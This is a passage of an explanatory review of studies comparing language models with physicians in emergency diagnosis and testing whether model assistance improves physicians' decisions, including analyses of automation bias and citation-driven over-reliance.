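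The two physicians compared with o1 in the Boston study were specialists in internal medicine, but news coverage often misidentified them, as in KIOS's headline *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). Internists routinely diagnose patients who have reached a ward, so they are a fair comparison at admission. They don't usually do triage or the first emergency assessment, where the model had its clearest lead. Emergency physicians might have done better at those stages, but nobody tested this. The article also gives no time limit for the two internists, and 50% after two minutes with a record would mean something different from 50% after twenty.

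The physicians in Microsoft's comparison had different resources in the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, 21 physicians averaged 20% on the *NEJM* cases. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that these physicians had restricted access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, which doctors use every day. Lapid reports that the physicians in the published comparison could use textbooks and the internet.

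The physicians' score rose to 36.1%, while the orchestrator's fell slightly, from 85.5% to 83.2%. The reference materials may not explain the whole rise, since a different group of physicians could also have done better. Still, the system's score went from more than four times the physicians' to a little over twice. Lapid mentions no help from colleagues even in the newer comparison. These cases were meant to be baffling, and a generalist with such a patient would normally call a specialist.

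The size of MIRA's lead depended on which physicians the researchers recruited. On the same 311 cases, MIRA was 10 percentage points ahead of the specialists and 17 ahead of the mixed group. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which tests a rival system, reports that each of the four specialists worked on a separate random share of the cases, so no two saw the same patient.

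Dividing the 311 cases among the physicians was efficient, but each physician saw only about 78, so one weak physician could have pulled down the average. We also can't calculate how often two of these specialists would have disagreed about the same patient, which would be the natural benchmark for MIRA's disagreements with the record. The physicians also took the history by questioning the simulated patient. This format doesn't disadvantage a language model, but it prevents a clinician from seeing whether the patient is sweating or holding his side.

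### Patients with an answer

Researchers can only mark a diagnosis right or wrong if somebody eventually established the correct one, so patients whose symptoms were never explained tend to be left out of these tests. Every patient in the MIRA evaluation had one of eight documented diseases. A system tested on such patients never has to report that it can't identify the cause, or that a stomach ache is probably harmless.

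The emergency samples also seem to consist of patients ill enough to be admitted. The third moment in the Boston study was admission to the hospital, and both MIRA's cases and Microsoft's emergency encounters come from records of admitted patients. Most people who visit an emergency department go home. For them, the physician often mainly has to decide whether they can leave safely, and the record may never contain a firm diagnosis.

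The *NEJM* cases are the most selective, because journals publish cases that are unusual. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor after weeks of fever, and two of them have a certain rare infection. A system flags those two, but also flags 50 people who don't have it. A set of published cases would include the two and none of the 50, so the system would score 100%. In a clinic, those 50 people would be sent for tests they didn't need. The orchestrator's lead over physicians was 47 percentage points on the *NEJM* cases but 34 on the emergency encounters, which are probably closer to ordinary practice.

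### Could the models have seen the cases before?

A model's training text may include published medical cases and their solutions, so the model could reproduce an answer without reasoning. Researchers call this training contamination, and they can test for it by comparing the model's performance on cases published before and after its training cutoff.

Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on *NEJM* conference cases published before and after its training cutoff. It was right in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.59). Judging from those percentages, only 34 of the 143 cases were later ones, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from memory.

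The other test material is less likely to have been memorised. The six diagnostic cases come from a 1990s study and have never been released publicly, so that test-takers can't memorise them. The records of the 76 emergency patients are private. Memorisation is therefore a poor explanation for o1's triage results, which matter most here.

Memorisation is harder to rule out for MIRA, since MIMIC-IV is public and a company could have trained a model on it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* gives some indirect evidence by comparing the accuracy of a newer version, MIRA-v2, on 437 admissions from its benchmark and 109 that the researchers added. Accuracy was 2 to 6 percentage points lower on the added admissions with each of three underlying models. Memorisation would produce such a drop, but so would slightly harder cases, and the difference amounts to between two and six patients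 out of 109.

### A right diagnosis and a right decision

Mr Duarte, the man with a cough and a fast pulse, probably has pneumonia. A model that gave this diagnosis at triage would score full marks in the Boston study. But the nurse has to decide how long he can wait, and she can put him at level 2 from his pulse and breathing without a diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues make the same point about their own results, writing that decisions in an emergency department often centre on triage, on where the patient should go next and on immediate treatment. They call their test of second opinions a proof of concept.

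In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur warns that a model might name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. Microsoft's cost estimates partly address this problem because they would reveal a system that orders too many scans, but a test's cost does not indicate how dangerous it is.

Other researchers have reported much less favourable results when models have incomplete information. A team at Mass General Brigham gave 21 publicly available chatbots 29 published cases in stages, adding examination findings and laboratory results. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information. But they failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis,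 the list of plausible explanations that a physician draws up before ordering tests.

Differences in scoring may explain much of the apparent contradiction between this result and o1's success at triage. In the Boston study, a list of diagnoses earned a high score if it included the right one, whatever else was on it. Marc Succi, who led the Mass General Brigham study, judges the list itself because it determines which tests come next. A list can contain the right answer and still omit a dangerous alternative that the physician needs to rule out. This explanation fits the finding that o1-preview had no significant advantage on "cannot-miss" diagnoses.

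### Why the results still count

None of these objections invalidates the Boston result. Many earlier studies gave models vignettes and had no physicians for comparison. Here o1 worked from the unedited records of real patients, physicians did the same task, and the graders usually couldn't tell the model's answers from the physicians'. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told KIOS his main conclusion was that the model works with the messy data of an emergency department. He doubted it would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

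The models in these studies are also old. Brodeur and colleagues note that newer models had replaced o1-preview before their article appeared, and they expect performance to hold up or improve. Work on MIRA-v2 supports this expectation. With the same prompts and tools, the agent was 86.5% accurate on the 437 benchmark admissions when it ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 92.8% accurate when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5. The 2026 scores are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what a current model can do on these tasks.

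The tasks have also become broader. Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, points out that earlier research mostly covered diagnostic support or exam questions, whereas MIRA takes each emergency patient from assessment to a plan of action. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* is more reserved, describing MIRA as a research development, not a system in use at hospitals, and noting that it matched or exceeded the physicians in many but not all conditions. TU Dresden (2026) itself says the higher accuracy came from "retrospective simulations".

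David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, who was not involved in the Boston study, told KIOS that the technology was quite accurate and possibly ready for wide use. He said it was still unclear how to bring it into clinical work in ways that improve care. The researchers agree with him that this needs trials with patients. Arjun Manrai, another senior member of the team, said that the findings don't support replacing doctors, whatever some companies may claim. Microsoft's researchers plan to test their system on triage in the waiting rooms of the same Boston hospital, according to Lapid.

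### What "physician-level" can mean

After a study of this kind, "physician-level" can mean that a system reached a certain score on a specific task, compared with a specific group of physicians under specific conditions. The phrase becomes misleading without those details.

For o1 at triage, "outperformed" means that the model read the text of the record, listed up to five diagnoses, and included the right one or something very close for 51 of 76 patients at one Boston hospital. Two internists with the same text did so for 42 and 38 patients. For MIRA, it means that the agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests from an old record, and named the documented disease in 273 of 311 cases. Four specialists, who each worked through a different share of those cases, named it in a total of 243.

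A hospital can use statements like these to ask whether its own patients resemble the ones in the study, whether its emergency physicians would do better than two internists, and whether a list of five diagnoses is what its staff need at triage. It still wouldn't know what happens when a physician reads the model's list before deciding.

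## Do physicians decide better with a model's help?

In recent trials on written or simulated cases, physicians usually decided better with a model's help than without it. The gains ranged from about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance, to about 20. But where researchers also tested the model alone, physicians with its help never clearly did better than the model and sometimes did much worse. Gains seem to be largest for physicians who know least about the problem, so tumour boards, whose members are specialists, may benefit less.

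### Two trials with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 that randomly assigned 50 US physicians to two groups. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and one group also had GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know the physician's group marked the whole answer, so sound reasoning earned points even when the final diagnosis was wrong.

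The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, an estimated 16 points higher than physicians working without it (interval 2 to 30). The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only three runs through the same six cases. A researcher had also refined the prompt beforehand, while the physicians got no training, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model at most once.

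Goh and colleagues' second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about what to do next for a patient. It randomised 92 physicians and used the same five cases on which o1-preview later scored 89%. This time GPT-4 improved physicians' scores, by 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, which also reports that the assisted physicians spent about 119 seconds longer on each case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time, since a physician who spends longer on a case can write a fuller answer and collect more points.

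On management, GPT-4 alone did no better than the physicians who used it, so those physicians had gained the full benefit available from the model. In diagnosis, where the model's lead was larger, physicians gained almost nothing from using it. Nobody has established why. Management answers are partly lists of things to remember, and a model may be better at reminding a physician of a forgotten step than at changing a diagnosis the physician already believes.

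### Who should go first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close the gap in diagnosis by improving how physicians worked with the model. They used the same six cases and a GPT-4 customised to produce its own diagnoses, compare them with the physician's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. A facilitator showed the 70 participants how to paste in the case, so they didn't have to write their own prompts. The final version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

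The trial randomised whether physicians saw the model's analysis before or after forming their own view. The 27 physicians in the model-first group saw it before. The 43 in the physician-first group wrote a complete answer, pasted it into the model along with the case, and then revised it. The model-first group averaged 85% and the physician-first group 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the model-first group scored significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer a physician would act on.

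Both groups beat physicians without a model, who averaged 75%. This baseline is weaker than a separate randomised group would have been, because it comes from the first answers of the physician-first group. Those physicians knew they would get help and might have tried less hard, and revising gave them a second look at the case, which can improve an answer by itself. The 75% is close to the 74% in the 2024 trial, which is reassuring. After revision, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

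Automation bias is still a worry when the model goes first, even though that group scored higher. GPT-4 alone averaged 87% on these cases, so physicians who simply followed it would have done well. Any harm from seeing the model's answer first would show up in cases where the model is wrong, and this trial had few of them.

The order also affected the model. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. Even so, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases where it had received that answer, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where it had not. Agreement from a model that has seen the physician's answer is therefore much weaker confirmation than it appears. If Mrs Keller's oncologist wants to ask a model whether she has missed anything in her plan to give drugs first, she would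 do better to describe the patient and leave out the plan.

### Harder cases and newer models

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the records of 107 consecutive patients referred to a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each case, and one of the two, chosen at random, had AMIE's help. Both could see the original scans and traces, while AMIE received only the written reports. The records were old, so the trial did not affect any patient's care.

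One of three subspecialists then compared the two assessments of each patient without knowing which was assisted. The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 14 of the assisted assessments and 26 of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 19 assisted assessments and 40 unassisted ones. These are the trial's strongest results, although only one person judged each pair and all three judges worked at the clinic where the researchers had developed AMIE's prompts.

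The main result is less certain. The subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment for 50 patients and the unassisted one for 35, with 22 ties. O'Sullivan and colleagues report this as statistically significant (P = 0.02), but they used a test meant for preference rates from two separate sets of patients, and both rates here come from the same patients. With the ties left out, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 35 about 13% of the time. The article also concludes that AMIE made assessments faster, but this is based on the cardiologists' own impressions rather than measured times.

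AMIE's responses included invented information of likely clinical importance in 6.5% of cases, according to the cardiologists who used it. In one case, it described an abnormal muscle pattern that wasn't in the imaging report, then retracted the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues are reassured that supervising cardiologists caught most of these errors. But the 6.5% includes only the errors the cardiologists noticed, so it can't show how many they missed.

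The gain was larger in kidney medicine. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 participants, three quarters of them nephrologists, worked on up to ten difficult cases. Those in the assisted group answered first, then saw a fixed set of suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Their final three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

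Before seeing any suggestion, the assisted group answered 25.4% of cases correctly, compared with 37.2% in the other group. The assisted physicians may have been weaker by chance, or they may have put in less effort because help was coming. Either way, comparing their answers before and after assistance would have shown a gain of 32 percentage points, while the randomised comparison shows 20. The comparison group had no reference works or search engine, so the gain over a nephrologist's normal way of working would probably be smaller.

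In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians question a simulated patient aloud, rather than read a written case that gives all the facts at once. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened in and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the physicians had no help, not even a search engine. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

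The physicians' final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones. After adjustment for the mix of physicians and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Physicians also ranked the right diagnosis first more often with assistance, but this gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

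### Why the pair rarely beats the model alone

In four of these trials it's possible to set the physicians' gain beside the model's lead over physicians who worked without it:

| Trial | Model | Model's lead over unassisted physicians | Physicians' gain with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 16 points | 2 points |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | GPT-4 | about 7 points | about 7 points |
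| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 12 points | 10 points (model first), 7 points (physician first) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 40 points | 20 points |

Two doctors of different strengths who discuss a case will do better than either alone only if they can tell which of them is right when they disagree. Suppose a physician and a model each diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 50, only the model about 30, only the physician about 10, and neither about the last 10. The physician alone is therefore right about 60 patients, and the model alone about 80.

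When the physician reads the model's answers, nothing changes for the 50 patients about whom both were right, and probably nothing for the 10 about whom both were wrong. The result depends on the 40 patients in between:

accuracy with help = both right + (a × only model right) + (k × only physician right)

Here a is the share of the model's correct answers that the physician accepts after first answering wrongly, which researchers call relative AI reliance. The share of the physician's own correct answers that the physician keeps after wrong advice is k, or relative self-reliance. A physician who accepts half of the correct advice and resists nine tenths of the wrong advice scores 50 + 15 + 9 = 74, which is above the physician's unaided 60 but below the model's 80. To match the model with the same k, the physician would have to accept 21 of the 30 correct suggestions instead of 15.

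Accepting every suggestion would give a score of 80, with the physician adding nothing. Accepting half of them at random would give 70, halfway between accepting none and accepting all. Only a physician who can tell good suggestions from bad ones can score above 80, up to a maximum of 90.

In the nephrology trial, physicians corrected 85 (48%) of the 178 answers that they had initially got wrong and GPT-5 had got right. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong. But judging from the published percentages, those 69 are all the initially correct answers, including the ones where GPT-5 agreed, so the figure doesn't show how often physicians resisted bad advice. The next section covers studies that measured this, including one on citations in dermatology.

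A physician may have a reasonable case for rejecting a model's correct diagnosis if she has never come across the disease, because a correct suggestion and an invented one may look equally odd to her. Recognising a diagnosis can be easier than thinking of it, so a nephrologist who has merely forgotten a disease may realise at once, when she sees it on the model's list, that it explains the findings.

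Radiologists have shown the same reluctance with a different kind of AI, one that reads images. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which the system was more accurate than most of them, yet using it didn't improve their average accuracy. The researchers attributed this to them giving its output too little weight. The system helped most when the radiologist was unsure and its confidence was high.

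Poor prompting could also have held back the physicians in the 2024 trial. Everett and colleagues removed that obstacle, and their physicians came close to the model's score, which fits this explanation. But their participants were also more used to such tools, so comparing the two trials can't prove that prompting was the cause.

Good judgement about whether to believe the physician or the model also cannot help when both give the same wrong answer. In the Spanish consultations, the assistant produced suggestions in the unassisted condition too, but nobody saw them. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 47 of those consultations, and in 19 of the 47 (40%) the physician independently put the same wrong diagnosis first. When physicians could see a wrong leading suggestion, they gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). The increase may reflect overreliance, but it was not statistically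 significant.

### Why specialists gain less

By the same arithmetic, stronger physicians should gain less. Suppose a specialist and the same model are both right about 72 of the 100 patients, only the model is right about 8, only the specialist is right about 10, and neither is right about 10. The specialist alone scores 82. If she also accepts half of the model's good advice and rejects nine tenths of the bad, she scores 72 + 4 + 9 = 85. She gains 3 points, compared with the first physician's 14. If she always followed the model, her score would fall to 80.

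The clearest results by seniority come from stroke care. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, gave 12 Chinese physicians the cases of 161 patients with suspected stroke. The physicians chose between a clot-dissolving drug, removing the clot through a catheter, standard medical treatment, and a diagnosis other than ischaemic stroke. The researchers randomised cases to review with or without advice from a system running on DeepSeek-R1, and counted the decision of the hospital's multidisciplinary team as correct.

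Physicians' accuracy was 73.1% without the system and 88.6% with it. It rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among junior non-specialists, from 66.7% to 85.0% among senior non-specialists, and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior stroke specialists. Experts did not improve significantly. With the system, non-specialists were about as accurate as junior stroke specialists.

The study included only two experts, too few to establish that experts in general don't benefit. Standard medical treatment was the right answer for 112 of the 161 patients, so a program that always chose it would have scored about 70%, better than the unassisted juniors and nearly as good as the average unassisted physician. The published design is unclear. Yan and colleagues write that a single physician judged each case once, which would give 161 decisions, but the confidence interval around their main result is so narrow that it would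 require roughly 2,000, about as many as if all 12 physicians had judged every case.

The Spanish study had similar results. The assistant's benefit was 34.8 percentage points for the weakest quarter of physicians, with no clear benefit for the strongest quarter. The benefit was 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases, but assisted physicians did 7.7 points worse in the easiest quarter.

These differences are almost certainly exaggerated, because the researchers used the unassisted results to decide which cases were hard and which physicians were weak. Each case had only about three unassisted attempts. If three physicians happened to miss a diagnosis, the case counted as very hard, and the next physicians would probably have done better on it even without help. Accuracy on a case that every unassisted physician got right could only stay the same or fall. Cusacovich and colleagues treat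 the analysis as a source of hypotheses.

Other trials didn't find this pattern, though none could rule it out. In the nephrology trial, the benefit did not vary significantly with specialty or experience, but the trial was too small to detect such differences reliably. Goh and colleagues found no clear benefit for either residents or attending physicians.

Specialists can also have plenty to gain from a model's help. Three quarters of the participants in the nephrology trial were nephrologists, but the cases were so hard that unassisted participants found the answer little more than a third of the time. The cardiologists who used AMIE were specialists too, but they were working on diseases that they would normally refer to someone more specialised. The potential gain depends on how much the physician already knows about the particular question compared with the model, and a job title is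 only a rough guide to that.

None of these trials gave a model to a tumour board. A board's members are specialists who can correct one another, so a model that raises a junior doctor's accuracy by 20 points may do very little for a board on routine cases. It could also do harm if members gave up correct views too easily. A board is more likely to benefit when the members present lack the relevant expertise, such as when a general hospital sees a rare sarcoma or the pancreatic surgeon can't attend.

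The model may be more useful before the meeting than during it. Physicians like the junior doctor who wrote Mrs Keller's summary gained most in the stroke study, and AMIE's clearest benefit was fewer omissions. If a model had suggested the missing heart ultrasound a week earlier, it would have helped her board even if no specialist learned anything new from it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning cases to be prepared with or without a model and counting how often the board has to postpone a decision.

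### What trials on test cases can establish

These trials assign access to the model at random, so they can show that access caused better decisions. Studies of models working alone can't show this, and neither can user satisfaction surveys. In Everett and colleagues' trial, at least 95% of participants in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, but their answers still got worse in some cases. The causal result applies to the trial's cases and working conditions. Physicians usually spent about an hour on a handful of cases, with no other patients waiting.

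A trial that lasts an hour can't show what habits a physician will form over longer use of a model. She may stop working out her own answer before reading the model's if it is usually right, or stop consulting it after one alarming mistake. Either change would alter the shares of good and bad advice she accepts, and therefore how much the model helps her. She might also get better at spotting the model's typical errors.

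The Spanish consultations took 35 seconds longer with the assistant, which would add about 17 minutes to a day with 30 patients. In practice, a triage nurse with a queue may not have 35 seconds to spare for each patient. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies that measured time and found no overall difference, but the plausible range ran from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

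Better answers on test cases may also leave patient outcomes unchanged. Many illnesses get better whichever of two reasonable treatments a doctor picks, and a correct decision doesn't help if the drug is out of stock or the patient doesn't come back. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that in a large trial in Kenyan primary care, a model improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

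## When do physicians accept a wrong recommendation?

Physicians seem most likely to accept a wrong recommendation when it comes with apparent evidence, such as a passage from a guideline. In the most detailed study so far, physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The same physicians were much more accurate overall with the model's help, so their average accuracy did not show this problem.

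*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) divides the mistakes that come from automation bias, or too much deference to a system, into two types. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice, for example if a model proposes level 4 for Mr Duarte and the nurse agrees despite his fast pulse. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt, for example if the nurse stops looking at the pulse because a model that flags dangerous vital signs hasn't flagged any.

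Relative AI reliance is how often the physician accepts the model's answer when only the model is right, and relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer when only she is right. Ideally both would be 100%. Automation bias produces high AI reliance and very low self-reliance. Low AI reliance is the opposite failure, and the next section describes clinicians in Kenya who did not always act on correct alerts.

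Average accuracy combines the rate at which doctors accept good suggestions with the rate at which they accept bad ones. Suppose two equally good junior doctors each see 100 cases with a model's help. For each of them, only the model is right in 20 cases and only the doctor in 4. The first doctor accepts 12 of the 20 good suggestions and rejects all four bad ones. The second accepts 16 of the good suggestions and all four bad ones. Both get 12 more cases right than they would alone. Now suppose an update makes the model worse, so that only the model is right in 10 cases and only the doctor in 10. If each doctor accepts good and bad suggestions at the same rates as before, the first gets 6 more cases right than they would alone, and the second gets 2 fewer.

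### Forty-six physicians and a model with citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in dermatology. They built CORA, a retrieval system that searches European skin disease guidelines and a standard textbook, and searches again if the first results look insufficient. The version physicians used ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could host on its own computers.

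Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The invitation didn't mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong, and nobody told the physicians afterwards whether it had been. This test is more realistic than experiments in which researchers plant the errors, because CORA made these errors itself.

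When physicians reconsidered their answers with CORA, their accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from looking at each question twice, because no comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

Chanda and colleagues then separated the decisions in which a physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer from those in which none seemed to:

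| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Only the physician right: physician kept the answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians accepted 77% of its right answers in the first row and abandoned their own right answer in 65% of the cases in the second row. They were almost as easy to persuade when CORA was wrong as when it was right. Without a supportive citation, they were much more selective, but they also rejected two thirds of CORA's right answers.

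From the same counts, CORA alone would have been right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians were right at first in 521 decisions, and CORA was wrong in 48 of these, so both were right in 473. Only CORA was right in another 171. A separate analysis of 192 questions also gives 87.5%. Most raters found a supportive citation for 80.2% of the questions, and CORA answered 92.9% of those correctly, compared with 65.8% of the rest. A physician who copied CORA every time would have scored about five percentage points higher than the assisted physicians did.

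When a citation seemed supportive and only CORA or the physician was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions. Physicians who switched to its answer were therefore more likely to gain a correct answer than to lose one, which makes it harder to call every switch a bias. But hospitals usually justify keeping a physician in charge by saying that she will catch the model's errors. Her value as a check depends on the other 23 decisions, where she was right and CORA was wrong, and she can't catch those errors if she copies its answer.

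A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the model's answer is correct. Suppose a model recommends starting Mrs Keller on HER2-blocking drugs at once, and cites a guideline that recommends them before surgery for a tumour like hers. The passage is real and relevant, but it doesn't cover patients who have had a heart attack, as she did four years ago. An oncologist who checks only that the citation exists and matches the diagnosis would find nothing wrong.

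The strongest figures in this study are the least certain. The rate at which physicians resisted wrong advice with a supportive citation is based on 23 decisions, and its confidence interval is 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also asked physicians for their opinion of the citations after showing them CORA's answer, rather than assigning supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely both to see support in the passage and to switch, in which case the citation may not have caused the change. Some questions may also have been more confusing, leading to both misleading passages and uncertain first answers.

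The answer key is another weak point. Chanda and colleagues' argument that no source can truly have supported a wrong answer depends on the key being right. The questions came mostly from public exam collections, and current guidelines might contradict an old key. If so, a physician recorded as losing a right answer may have been following better evidence than the examiners had.

The study design probably made CORA look better than it would in a clinic. The researchers used only the 45.5% of available questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence. They also highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage and hid the source names, so physicians judged the text without knowing whether it came from a guideline or a textbook. A busy clinician would see the source's name and might never open the passage.

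### When help turns to harm

The two rates make it possible to estimate when a model stops helping. The number of right answers that physicians gain is:

gain = (reliance × cases where only the model is right) − ((1 − self-reliance) × cases where only the physician is right)

For the dermatology study, the formula gives a net gain of 0.643 × 171 − 0.354 × 48, or 110 − 17 = 93 right answers. The actual gain was 87 because physicians gave up 23 right answers, 17 after wrong advice from CORA and six when CORA had also given the right answer. The formula assumes that physicians never give up a right answer when CORA agrees with it.

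The gain falls to zero when the two products are equal, which happens when the ratio of cases where only the physician is right to cases where only the model is right equals reliance / (1 − self-reliance). With the overall rates, that is 0.643 / 0.354, or about 1.8 to 1. The ratio in the study was 48 to 171, or about 0.28 to 1, so CORA's help was far from becoming harmful.

The threshold is roughly 4 to 1 without citations that seem supportive, and drops to about 1.2 to 1 (0.769 / 0.652) with them. A threshold of 1 to 1 would mean that physicians accepted right and wrong advice equally often, whether they took all of it or picked at random. At 1.2 to 1, physicians' own judgement did little to protect them from wrong advice.

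The thresholds are rough estimates. Given only the uncertainty in self-reliance, the overall threshold could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.0, and the threshold for supportive citations could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.6.

These rates matter most for specialists. The previous section imagined a specialist who was the only one right in 10 of 100 cases, while only the model was right in 8. With the overall rates from the dermatology study, she would gain between one and two right answers from the model's help. With the rates for supportive citations, she would lose less than one, so the model would be of no use to her. The less expert physician in the same example, who alone was right in 10 cases while only the model was right in 30, would gain about 17. Showing both physicians the same citations could therefore help the less expert one without helping the specialist.

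All this assumes that the rates stay fixed when the model, the cases or the physicians change, but they would probably change too. Physicians who noticed more mistakes might become more suspicious, which would raise the threshold. Specialists might also be less likely than the average participant to abandon a right answer. But users of a model that is almost always right may stop checking it, so that self-reliance falls as errors become rare. A hospital would have to measure the rates among its own staff, and measure them again after a major update.

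### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers who study responses to wrong advice often have to create the advice, because a good model makes too few errors. The best-known example predates work on language models in diagnosis. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product, which didn't exist, had rated how suspicious each mammogram looked. The researchers made the first 10 ratings correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

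Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for moderately experienced readers were 81.3% and 24.8%, and those for the most experienced were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The suggestions were wrong much more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so these figures don't predict how often readers in a screening programme would make mistakes.

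*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* applied the same idea to ChatGPT-4o in 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's prepared recommendations. For half the physicians, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

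Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include three vignettes on which both groups had error-free advice. If the errors in the other three vignettes did not affect diagnoses on these, the unadjusted gap in first-choice accuracy on the vignettes with errors was about 29 points.

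The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but their design can't separate that bias from the benefit of correct advice. The comparison group received correct recommendations for all six vignettes, and no group worked without a model. A physician who spotted all three errors and worked out those cases alone would still probably have scored lower than one who had been given the right answers. Part of the 14-point gap therefore reflects help that only the comparison group received. To measure self-reliance, the researchers would have needed to record each physician's answer before showing the recommendation, as in the dermatology study.

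*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below what participants managed without help. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. The difficulty of checking may explain why a physician can resist a wrong drug dose, which she can check in a minute, but not a wrong diagnosis of a disease she has never seen.

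*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. A senior colleague's mistaken remark at a tumour board could therefore mislead the other members just as a model's wrong recommendation could, although they can at least question the colleague.

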